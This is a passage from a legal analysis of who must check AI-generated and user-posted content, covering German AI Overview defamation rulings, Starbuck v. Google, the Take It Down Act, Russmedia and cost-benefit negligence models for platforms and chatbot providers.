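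On 4 March 2025 the same court applied this duty to deepfakes. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter, had complained about a video in which he appeared to advertise a weight-loss product. MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* explains that a host notified of one such post must also block posts with equivalent content, without further notice. According to SKW Schwarz, which represented von Hirschhausen, equivalent posts include those with identical text and images. The court also included copies with superficial changes, such as a different crop, colour filter or frame. heise's *Doctor wins in court* says the ruling gives Meta a much greater duty to combat deepfakes.

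The duty is reasonable because the platform has already made the difficult decision that von Hirschhausen did not make the advertisement. Software can then look for the same pictures and sound. A new deepfake with a different script and background would be harder to find, and it is much less clear whether the first complaint covers it.

### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires online services that mainly carry users' own material to remove, on request, intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI-made ones. The services had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. A request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The service then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts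 to find and remove known identical copies.

A service that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if publishing the image was lawful. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has been able to enforce the removal duty since 19 May 2026. Victims cannot sue under the Act for a missed deadline.

Complaints suit this material especially well because the person in the image knows better than any moderator whether she consented, and a platform can match identical files automatically. But the search duty is narrower than Frankfurt's. Someone who asks an AI tool for a slightly different fake image produces a new file, so the victim may have to send another request and wait another 48 hours.

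### Blocking a claim that a model can reword

A 2013 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), reproduced by comparazionedirittocivile.it (2013), concerned search suggestions automatically generated by Google's autocomplete function. When people typed a businessman's name, it suggested "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He complained that no search result connected him with either. The court held that Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance, but once it had notice of a violation it had to prevent a repeat, which it could do by suppressing two pairs of words.

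A chatbot's claim is much harder to suppress than a post. Deleting a post removes that copy, and software can match other copies against it. A language model generates each answer afresh, so there is usually no stored sentence to delete. If a man complains about a false answer that he "was convicted of embezzlement", the next user might read that he "went to prison for stealing from his employer", and the company has to recognise that this is the same accusation.

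Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023) argues that an AI company might meet the actual malice standard if it was told about a specific fabrication and refused to act. A Volokh Conspiracy blog post taken from a draft of the article, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, describes how a company could respond. In its example, a chatbot says that a man called R.R. pleaded guilty to a federal crime and supports this with invented press quotations. After R.R. complains, an employee searches the publications and finds neither the quotations nor any record of a prosecution. The company can then block the accusation without retraining the model. It adds the accusation to a table of forbidden claims, and a filter checks each answer against the table before the user sees it.

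Volokh admits that such a filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless mentions of R.R., but he asks only for reasonable steps. Users who trick a chatbot into repeating a blocked claim probably know that the result is unreliable, so the filter matters most for people who innocently ask about R.R. Volokh would make a company that says filtering is impossible prove it, since AI companies already filter other kinds of output. He compares AI companies with bookshops, which can be liable once they learn that a book they sell is defamatory.

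Volokh is inclined not to make the company investigate when a chatbot accurately repeats an accusation from a credible source, even if the accused person disputes it. He would require the company to act when the chatbot has invented quotations.

The hardest part is probably distinguishing an assertion from a report about it. A filter that stops a chatbot from calling R.R. a criminal should still let it explain that R.R. complained about being called one, and should allow true statements about another person with the same name. A filter that blocks every mention of the name prevents both. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it tried to write certain names, among them Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but it also kept users from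 learning anything true about him. A second language model that compares meanings should do better than a list of names, though it would need extra computing for each answer it checks.

In Volokh's view, an AI company can avoid liability for knowing falsehood by blocking a false statement once it is notified of it. But he says there is good reason to hold AI companies liable in some cases where a bookshop would not be, because they create the programs that produce the falsehoods.

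### Starbuck v. Google

The Delaware Superior Court decided *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. The plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he complained repeatedly. At this stage the judge, Meghan Adams, had to assume that his factual allegations were true.

According to Starbuck, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X on 13 December, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him that day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

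Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs dated 14 August to 17 October 2025. The first five appeared two days after the second letter and included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that his nanny had accused him of abuse and neglect. Later outputs referred to a fictitious former wife and a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order. Four outputs, on different days, placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The last was a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that Google's AI also invented the sources for its claims. Google did not argue that any of the 22 outputs was true.

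Google described the dispute differently in public. A spokesperson quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* said the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that Google had addressed in 2023. But the 22 outputs do not include Bard's 2023 statements, which are part of the history.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown who received the outputs, had not properly alleged damage under the law of Tennessee, where he lives, and had not alleged facts showing actual malice. The parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that he is a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

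Much of the argument about actual malice concerned the complaints. Google objected that the posts on X were about Bard, that Starbuck had not said what the two letters contained, and that lawyers rather than engineers had received them. The judge kept the posts in the case because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, and the two might share the same fault. She had not seen the letters, but she thought it possible that they identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for the outputs, who could have acted but did nothing. That possibility is enough at this stage under Delaware's rules.

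Starbuck must later prove what individuals knew, because a plaintiff suing an organisation has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Earlier cases give little guidance on who those people are when software generates the text. The judge was not convinced that Google's lawyers fell outside that group. She also declined to disregard the allegation that Google's AI had told Starbuck its makers had deliberately biased it against him.

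The ruling only lets the case proceed. The judge did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck, that his letters gave adequate notice, or that an AI company must block a claim after a complaint. Google had accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. No later ruling had emerged by early December 2026. In September, Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) still described the theory about deliberate bias as "sensational". Starbuck later dropped a similar case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

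If the letters mentioned the Capitol claim, four repetitions within two weeks would be strong evidence that Google had ignored a specific warning. If they complained only in general terms that Google's AI was lying about him, the company could answer that nobody had told it about the nanny or shooting claims. Requiring a separate complaint for each claim would work badly for chatbots, which can generate a new accusation each time. Once a chatbot has made several serious false claims about the same person, it seems fair to expect the company to check more of the chatbot's output about that person than the sentences already reported.

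### Harm before anyone complains

The greatest weakness of the complaint-based view is that it does not protect the first people harmed. MSN showed Fanning's photograph on its Irish homepage for hours, and even a prompt response to a complaint would have come after some readers had seen it. The people who lose money to a fraudulent advertisement may not be the ones who complain. Von Hirschhausen could recognise that the advertisement featuring him was fake, but a viewer who trusted him might find out only after paying.

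Chatbots make the problem worse because a person can search for a defamatory article about himself but can't see the answers a chatbot gives other people. Starbuck says Bard had been spreading falsehoods about him for about two months before he found out. Someone less well known might never learn that an employer rejected her because of a chatbot's false answer. The view assumes that victims will discover the harm, which is often unrealistic with chatbots.

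Defenders of this view can reply that the author of a false post is liable from the start. That argument works for platforms when the victim can find the author, but it is much weaker for an AI model provider, because there may be no other author. Defenders can also reply that checking everything in advance would block a great deal of lawful speech. That argument is strong for ordinary posts but weaker for paid advertisements, which are fewer and come from a customer. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice required an online marketplace to check certain advertisements before publication.

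### False complaints

Complaints can be false too. A politician may want to have an accurate report removed before an election, and a company may want to hide a bad review. If an intermediary had to act on every complaint without assessing it, anyone could get material removed by complaining about it.

The Digital Services Act has several protections against false complaints. Complainants must normally give reasons, their name and a statement of good faith. A host that removes a post must explain why to the user who posted it, and larger platforms must let that user appeal. Larger platforms must also, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. The Take It Down Act has weaker protections. It requires a good-faith statement but creates no specific penalty for a false request and no procedure for the uploader to object. Because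 a service must decide within 48 hours and is legally protected if it removes the image, it has little reason to resist a doubtful request.

Volokh accepts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that liability for AI output would bring many more legal claims, "sound or not". His distinction between invented and disputed facts would help intermediaries sort these claims. An employee can check in a few minutes whether a quotation appears in the newspaper that a chatbot named, but she cannot decide whether an anonymous source told a reporter the truth, and a complaint without evidence does not help her. In such a case the intermediary can reasonably leave an accurately reported accusation in place, but it should add the accused person's denial if it can.

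## The view that publishers must check before publication

Supporters of this view would require whoever creates a statement or chooses to publish it to check it before anyone else sees it. "Publisher" here means anyone in that role, including a newspaper, a search company that writes its own answers, or a private person who posts a chatbot's text.

The publisher that creates a statement is usually in the best position to check it. It has the draft and normally the material behind it, and can change the wording before the statement harms anyone. Readers have much less material to check the statement against. If 10,000 people read a false accusation and each needs five minutes to look up the source, they would need more than 800 hours in total for a check the publisher could have made once. Most of them will not check. The publisher also profits from publication, through advertising, subscriptions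 or people's continued use of its service. If it may publish without checking, it keeps that profit while the person it falsely accused bears the loss.

If checking starts only after a complaint, the accused person also has to discover the statement first, which is especially hard when it appears only in an AI system's answers to strangers. Two Munich publishing companies found such an answer in January 2026. Eight days after they complained, Google was still showing a similar one.

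### A false link between two publishers and a scam

In a case that the Munich Regional Court decided on 28 May, LG München I (2026), two related companies sought an injunction against Google over two AI Overviews. These are summaries of search results that Google's generative AI writes, with links to web pages. One company owns twelve publishing brands and runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond.

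When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. A search for both terms on 20 January produced an overview that began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices, and a search on 26 January produced a similar one. Between them, the two overviews claimed that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, sent bills based on telephone calls that had never taken place, and often changed names to avoid being traced. The overviews also advised readers on how to respond.

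Google's AI had mixed up companies and linked the publishers to firms they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later searches for the same terms produced a different overview, which included advice not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts, so the system could evidently give a correct and more useful answer.

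### The argument from authorship

Google relied on the German rule that a search engine has to act only after notice of an obvious violation. It argued that an overview merely summarises other people's pages. The court disagreed and treated each overview as Google's own statement. According to PPC Land, the court based this on the overview's wording, its invented claims and the position of the victims.

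The court noted that an ordinary results page consists of links and short extracts, whereas the overviews answered the question with a "yes", arranged the accusations under headings such as "typical scams" and ended with recommendations. None of the linked pages had that structure. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

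The court put more weight on the fact that Google's text included invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of constantly changing names.

The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the accusations. On this view, if Google had to remove only obvious violations, victims would have nobody to hold responsible for an invented claim that took some investigation to disprove.

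*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, questions the argument from wording because search engines have long ranked and organised information automatically, and it is not clear why doing so in full sentences should make the provider responsible for the content. This is a fair objection to a ruling based on wording alone. If an overview accurately condenses a newspaper article, the newspaper is still the main author, and anyone the article defames can sue the newspaper. But the objection does little to weaken the argument from invention, because an invented claim has no other author.

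The BGH had protected search engines partly because people could not find their way around the internet without them. The Munich judges said that links already meet this need and that an overview is a convenient but optional extra. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence for this.

### Could Google or its users have checked?

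The BGH's other reason, that a search engine has no contact with the people who write web pages, does not apply to the Munich overviews. Google could find out whether the law firm's article mentioned the publishers by checking the article itself. The Munich court held that Google could at least compare its own text with the pages it was based on, if necessary by automatic means.

Google argued that users could make the same comparison by following the links, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it. German press law protects people against misleading headlines because many readers look only at the front page. An overview can likewise be understood by itself, and the judges found nothing in the two overviews at issue to suggest that the content might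 be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

The point about usefulness is the most persuasive, since people read a summary to avoid reading the sources. The lack of warnings is weaker support for a general rule, because a company can easily add them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American court gave such warnings considerable weight.

### How far the Munich judgment goes

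The judgment is an interim injunction, which a court grants quickly and on limited evidence. It forbids Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. A German court can order someone to stop an infringement without finding fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless in January.

The publishers also lost on two points. One overview had said that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not think this damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained it. The court would not ban a conclusion that readers might have drawn for themselves. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%.

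The court also left open the main question for this view, which is whether Google must check a statement before anyone has pointed out that it could be unlawful. It said that one might consider requiring a check only after such a notice, but it did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. It did rule that Google's duty could not be limited to obvious violations. The judgment therefore strongly supports treating an AI summary as the company's own words, but only indirectly supports a duty to check before publication. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, concludes that a business now has to answer for everything its generative AI tells the public, but an interim ruling by a regional court is limited support for such a broad conclusion.

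A court in Aachen followed the Munich judges on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, which was brought by a doctor and former professor. A colleague had searched for his name together with the German word for suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an overview, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that all belonged to another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day and his lawyer wrote again on 15 September, but Google refused to act. The court held that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have detected the error if given the doctor's objections. As in Munich, the order was interim and came after complaints.

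*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal against the Munich judgment. No appeal decision had emerged by early December. Under German procedure, interim injunction cases cannot reach the BGH, so it could rule on the Munich dispute only if the parties began full proceedings. The BGH may deal with related questions sooner. According to Vetrugno, a court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the BGH.

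### Frankfurt and Berlin

Two other German decisions on AI Overviews went in Google's favour, but the facts were different. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a surgeon's case against Google. PPC Land explains that the surgeon lost because the court found that the overview was not false, though it accepted in principle that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business.

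In Berlin, a company from a perfume group took Google to court over "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. According to LG Berlin II (2026), a judgment of 1 June, users could ask Google for scent twins of a particular brand and get a list of sellers with links to their websites. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote imitations. It said expressly that its case did not depend on whether Google had failed to act after a complaint.

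The court rejected the claim. Trademark law forbids a company from using someone else's brand in its own commercial communication, and the court found that Google only created the technical conditions for presenting content from other websites. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) notes that the Berlin texts largely matched the ordinary search results and that each statement had a supporting link. The Munich texts went beyond their sources and gave advice.

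The legal questions also differed, so the two outcomes are compatible. A newspaper that prints an article comparing cheap perfumes with famous ones is the author of the article, but it is not selling perfume under the famous names. Similarly, Google could be the author of an overview without using a trademark in the legal sense.

The courts do disagree about who controls the answers. The Berlin judges found that Google does not steer their content, while the Munich judges found that nobody but Google could influence the algorithms. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls the Berlin ruling shaky on this point, because the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answer looks. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation.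 The Decoder has the better argument about control, because even though Google may not know what a particular overview will say, it decides whether to show one, how closely the text must follow its sources and what happens when the text departs from them.

### Russmedia and checks on advertisements

The clearest European duty to check before publication comes from a case that did not involve AI. Someone placed an advertisement on the Romanian online marketplace publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that the advertisement used her image and personal data without her consent. It also included her telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the marketplace, removed the advertisement within about an hour of her complaint. That was about as quickly as a complaint-based rule could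 reasonably demand, but other websites had already copied the advertisement, and she still had to deal with the copies.

On 2 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that, before publication, a marketplace operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person the data describe or has that person's explicit consent (*Skydd av personuppgifter*, 2025, the court's press release in Swedish).

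The ruling rests on the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, because it already regulates publishing. Under the GDPR, a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, needs a lawful reason before it uses the data, whether or not anyone later complains. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller because it published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Claims about a person's sex life are sensitive data even when they are false. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, explain that a marketplace cannot use the legal protection for hosts to avoid its GDPR duties.

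Russmedia had to check who was advertising and whether the person in the advertisement had agreed, which is much easier than finding out whether every advertisement was true. Sending a confirmation code to the telephone number in the advertisement, for example, would have alerted the woman before anyone else saw it. The same check would work for a deepfake, since the marketplace needs the person's consent whether a camera or an AI system made the picture.

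It is much less clear how the ruling applies to other services. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) notes that lawyers can read it broadly or narrowly, and that different groups already do. Read narrowly, it covers marketplaces that publish advertisements for their own commercial purposes, while a broad reading covers any platform that makes money by organising its users' material. In *Online platforms' EU data-protection duties thrown into doubt by ECJ ruling*, Brandstätter (2025) expected much wider consequences for platforms, including social media.

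Under the broad reading, a social network would have to check every post for sensitive data before publishing it. If a post said that a colleague had cancer, for example, the network would have to detect the health data and ask about the colleague's consent before anyone could read the post. A marketplace has far fewer advertisements to check, and its advertisers are customers who already fill in a form. The case for prior checks is therefore strong for sexual and medical advertisements but weak for ordinary conversation.

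The GDPR also protects only people. The Munich court refused to apply it to the two publishers because they were companies. They had to rely instead on the German law that protects a business's reputation. A company that appears in a false advertisement would similarly be unable to rely on *Russmedia*.

### People who publish a chatbot's text

The argument from authorship also applies to individuals. In one Beijing Internet Court case, a man had posted an AI-written video script without checking it. He was more like BNN than like someone reading an AI Overview, because he had the text in front of him and decided to publish it. A chatbot's provider usually cannot tell which answers a user will publish, and a court in Hangzhou has declined to hold a provider liable for a chatbot's false answer. If users could blame the chatbot for what they post, nobody would be responsible for turning a private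 error into a public accusation.

An individual cannot be expected to check facts as thoroughly as a newsroom, but he can search for the name of anyone the script accuses and leave out any accusation he finds no support for.

### Is prior checking possible at scale?

Opponents of this view argue that nobody can check so much material in advance. A newspaper can check an article once for all its readers, but according to the Berlin judgment, Google generates a new AI overview for every search, so a particular overview may have only one reader. No company could employ enough people to read every overview, so any routine check has to be automatic and cheap.

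But checking whether known sources support a text is very different from open-ended fact-checking, which asks whether a claim is true and may require unpublished documents and witnesses who disagree. The objection conflates the two. Software can do much of the comparison with known sources. It can separate an overview into individual claims, find the passage that supposedly supports each one, confirm that the passage concerns the same person or company, and delete any claim that has no support.

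In the Munich case, even a crude version of this check would probably have caught the error. The overview cited the law firm's article as evidence about the publishers, and a search of the article for their names would have found nothing. The check would also help in less dramatic cases. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study which found that AI Overviews regularly contain claims that their cited sources do not support.

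The mistake in the Aachen case would be harder to catch before publication. Software that looks only for matching words could attach one professor's conviction to another with a similar career, so it would also have to compare details such as the university, the medical specialty and the dates. The court was confident that Google's AI would have detected the mistake if given the doctor's objections. Before publication there are no objections, so a prior check would miss some errors that a complaint would reveal.

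Comparison with sources also cannot detect errors in the sources. Google defended some of its claims by pointing to customer reviews, and the Munich court accepted that the accusations of ignoring enquiries and withholding digital content that customers had paid for might have come from such reviews. It still ruled against Google on these claims because they were damaging enough that Google had to show they were true, not just that it had copied them accurately. Complaints from unknown customers on websites that do not check them were not enough.

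That does not oblige Google to investigate how a publisher treats its customers. It can leave the accusation out, or say that some reviewers have complained and link to the reviews. The second option is more informative, and it is probably safer than an unqualified "yes", although the court did not rule on such wording. A company could also make its system rely more on some sources than others. An accurate AI summary of an Associated Press dispatch seems to deserve the same protection as a newspaper's reprint, because the agency has a record of accuracy that an anonymous reviewer lacks.

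Some chatbot answers have no known sources because the model produces them from its training without consulting any page. Nobody can compare such an answer with a source unless the provider first makes the system search for evidence. That extra step may not be worthwhile for a question about cooking, but it seems reasonable to require either a source or no answer when the claim is that a named person committed a crime.

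The scale objection is strongest for platforms, which do not control how much their users write, and much weaker for companies that generate the material themselves. BNN, for example, could have published fewer stories. Google can show an ordinary list of links whenever an overview fails the comparison, and users can still find the same pages.

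## The view that care should depend on cost and risk

People who hold this view would require a check, whether before publication or after a complaint, only when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Their main argument is that pointless checks take time from useful ones. A newsroom with one fact-checker does more good by having her check a bribery allegation than the restaurant listings. Excessive checking also harms the public by delaying news and causing filters to block lawful posts. They also object to simply waiting for complaints, because a company that does so may ignore a danger it could have removed for a few cents.

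### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand, who had decided *The T.J. Hooper*, gave this view its best-known form fifteen years later in another case about barges, *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour, which then broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee, the man who looked after it, had left the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

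The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the bargee's absence. Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He noted that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that a bargee had to go ashore sometimes. Given the short January days and wartime traffic, he thought it fair to require someone on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

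The formula works best for a single precaution that somebody left out. Suppose a reporter's time costs $60 an hour and she needs five minutes to compare a quotation with its source, so B is $5. If one in fifty quotations from an AI tool is wrong, she should check them whenever a wrong one causes more than $250 of harm on average. An invented quotation attributed to a party leader in a national newspaper could easily cause that much.

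*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars debate this definition of negligence, and warns that negligence by AI developers may be hard to prove because AI agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. But P is the probability of a kind of event, so nobody has to predict the particular one. The Anna C's owner could have known that barges in that harbour sometimes broke loose, but not that this one would do so at two in the afternoon. Likewise, a company can know that its chatbot occasionally makes up crimes and accuses people of them, without knowing whom it will accuse next.

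### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Several organisations could often have prevented the same harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Feng notes that lawyers often describe hosts this way. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that tort law sometimes holds intermediaries responsible for this reason even when someone else caused the harm.

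In Dave Fanning's case, BNN could have noticed more easily than anyone else that the photograph did not belong with the story. MSN would have needed much more effort to catch that error, but it could easily have noticed that BNN's journalists were publishing at an impossible speed. It therefore seems reasonable to expect BNN to check its stories and MSN to check its suppliers.

The cheapest avoider can change over time. A platform that could not reasonably have found a false post on its own may be able to remove it easily once somebody complains.

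Control also affects how much care is expected. Feng describes a copyright case from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court about a platform where users could train and share small add-on models for an image generator. The generator could not produce a specific picture of the Japanese character Ultraman from his name alone, but it did so consistently with an Ultraman add-on, which other users could reuse. The court held that this justified a higher standard of care, even without a complaint from the copyright owner. The add-on made infringement more likely and easier to recognise. Another Hangzhou court has since set AI providers' duties in tiers based on risk.

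### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should hold private parties liable for misconduct that they could disrupt by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions and considers how they apply to the internet:

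- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives they have.
- The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as an honest advertiser whose advertisement is late because of a check.

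A deepfake advertisement that uses a doctor's face to sell a useless remedy easily meets the first condition if the seller is anonymous and abroad. It often meets the second, because the ad network earns money by delivering it. The third is harder to meet, because the seller can go to another network. A duty on only one network might just move the fraud, so the duty should cover every network that could realistically carry the advertisement.

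Defamatory posts fit the theory less well. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away using a simple test, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough to supervise complicated conduct. Zittrain explains that policing defamation seems to require a chaperone, but the operator of a message board can't easily judge whether its users' posts are true. An editor who works closely with a writer can act as a chaperone, while an ad network that asks for proof of identity only has to be a bouncer.

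The theory does not cover an accusation that a chatbot invented, because there is no separate wrongdoer to deter. In that case, Hand's formula applies directly to the company that runs the chatbot.

Economists' support for gatekeeper duties is growing. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics does not justify broad immunity for platforms. Many wrongdoers cannot pay damages, and platforms can profit from the attention harmful material attracts. Much of the harm also falls on people who do not use the platform, so the platform has little financial reason to protect them. Automated monitoring has also made prevention more feasible.

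*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, is more sceptical. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to show. This objection is persuasive when the victim can sue a solvent newspaper, but much weaker when the only other defendant is an untraceable account.

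### When the check makes mistakes

Having a bargee on board does no damage to a sound barge. By contrast, a check for AI-generated fraud can miss harmful items and reject good ones. An imperfect check is worthwhile only if

s·p·L > c + f·(1−p)·V

Here s is the share of harmful items that the check catches, p is the frequency of harmful items, and L is the loss from each one. The cost of checking an item is c, the false positive rate is f, and V is the value lost by refusing a good item. The left side is the average loss that each check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the average loss from false positives.

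Suppose an ad network's check catches 80% of fraudulent advertisements and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Each check costs $0.50, each fraudulent advertisement causes a loss of $500, and refusing an honest one causes a loss of $20. If 1% of advertisements are fraudulent, the benefit is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500 = $4.00 per advertisement. The cost is $0.50 + 0.05 × 0.99 × $20 = $1.49 per advertisement, so the network should make the check.

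If only 0.1% of advertisements are fraudulent, the benefit of the check falls to $0.40 while the cost is about $1.50, so the network is not required to run it. The benefit equals the cost when about 0.37% of advertisements, or one in 267, are fraudulent. At 0.1%, even a free check would do more harm than good, because false alarms cost about $1.00 per advertisement. The network would need a more accurate check, and the accuracy of real detectors varies widely.

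The network could also respond to an alarm by asking the advertiser for proof of identity instead of refusing the advertisement. An honest advertiser might then lose only $2 from the delay. If the check still stopped as much fraud, it would be worthwhile at any frequency of fraud above about 0.15%.

*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a model, developed with the economist Pengfei Zhang, in which a platform faces a similar choice. The platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and can remove the item, leave it up or pay to find out for certain. Suppose investigating costs $5 and the losses are the same $500 and $20. A platform that bore both losses should leave up items with less than a 1% chance of being harmful, remove those above 75% and investigate the rest. If it could not investigate, it should remove everything above about 4%,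 although most items just above that threshold would be harmless.

### Checking the riskiest items first

An intermediary can check only some of the content it handles. Suppose the ad network receives a million advertisements, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If it checked them all, it would stop 800 of the fraudulent ones but also refuse 49,950 honest ones. Now suppose it uses a few simple signals, such as a new account or a famous face next to a promise of quick profits, to select 50,000 advertisements, including 600 of the fraudulent ones.

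| Advertisements checked | Fraudulent | Benefit per check | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $0.40 | $1.50 |
| The 50,000 riskiest | 600 | $4.80 | $1.49 |
| The other 950,000 | 400 | $0.17 | $1.50 |

Checking the risky group prevents $240,000 of harm at a cost of about $74,000. The plan is still worthwhile after adding the cost of sorting the advertisements to find that group, provided sorting costs less than about 16 cents per advertisement. A network that checked no advertisements may therefore have acted unreasonably, even if it proves that it could not sensibly have checked all one million.

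The network still runs 520 fraudulent advertisements, 120 that the check misses and 400 that nobody checks. Under this standard it is not negligent towards the people these advertisements cheat, at least until someone complains. Fraudsters will learn to avoid the signals, for example by buying old accounts, so the network has to keep measuring where the fraud is.

### Article 35 of the Digital Services Act

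The EU's Digital Services Act applies this approach to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* that Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The article lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one option but does not require any particular measure. A platform can therefore argue that a different measure would reduce the same risk at a lower cost.

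Article 35 differs from negligence because it concerns a platform's systems as a whole, and regulators do most of the enforcing. According to the foreword to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2023), the legal scholar Martin Husovec calls this principle "accountability not liability". A platform that neglects its duties is responsible for its own failure to help, not for everything the user did wrong. A platform with excellent systems would not breach Article 35 just because it missed one damaging deepfake.

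The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to reduce the risk that illegal material and material harmful to children will spread. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the regulator Ofcom had powers to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images. But the Act assumes that a user intentionally created the material, which is less clear when a platform's own AI makes it. The Digital Services Act may have the same gap, since some scholars argue that it doesn't cover material produced jointly by a user and a platform's AI. The economic argument still applies to such material, because a platform that runs the image generator usually has more ways to prevent the harm.

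### Conditional immunity in the United States

Section 230 generally protects a careless platform as fully as a careful one. In 2017 the legal scholar Danielle Citron and the journalist Benjamin Wittes proposed keeping the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. Such a service would remain immune even if it missed a particular post, but one that ignored obvious abuse could lose its protection. ICLE also recommends a duty of care, with procedural reforms to preserve the value of what users post.

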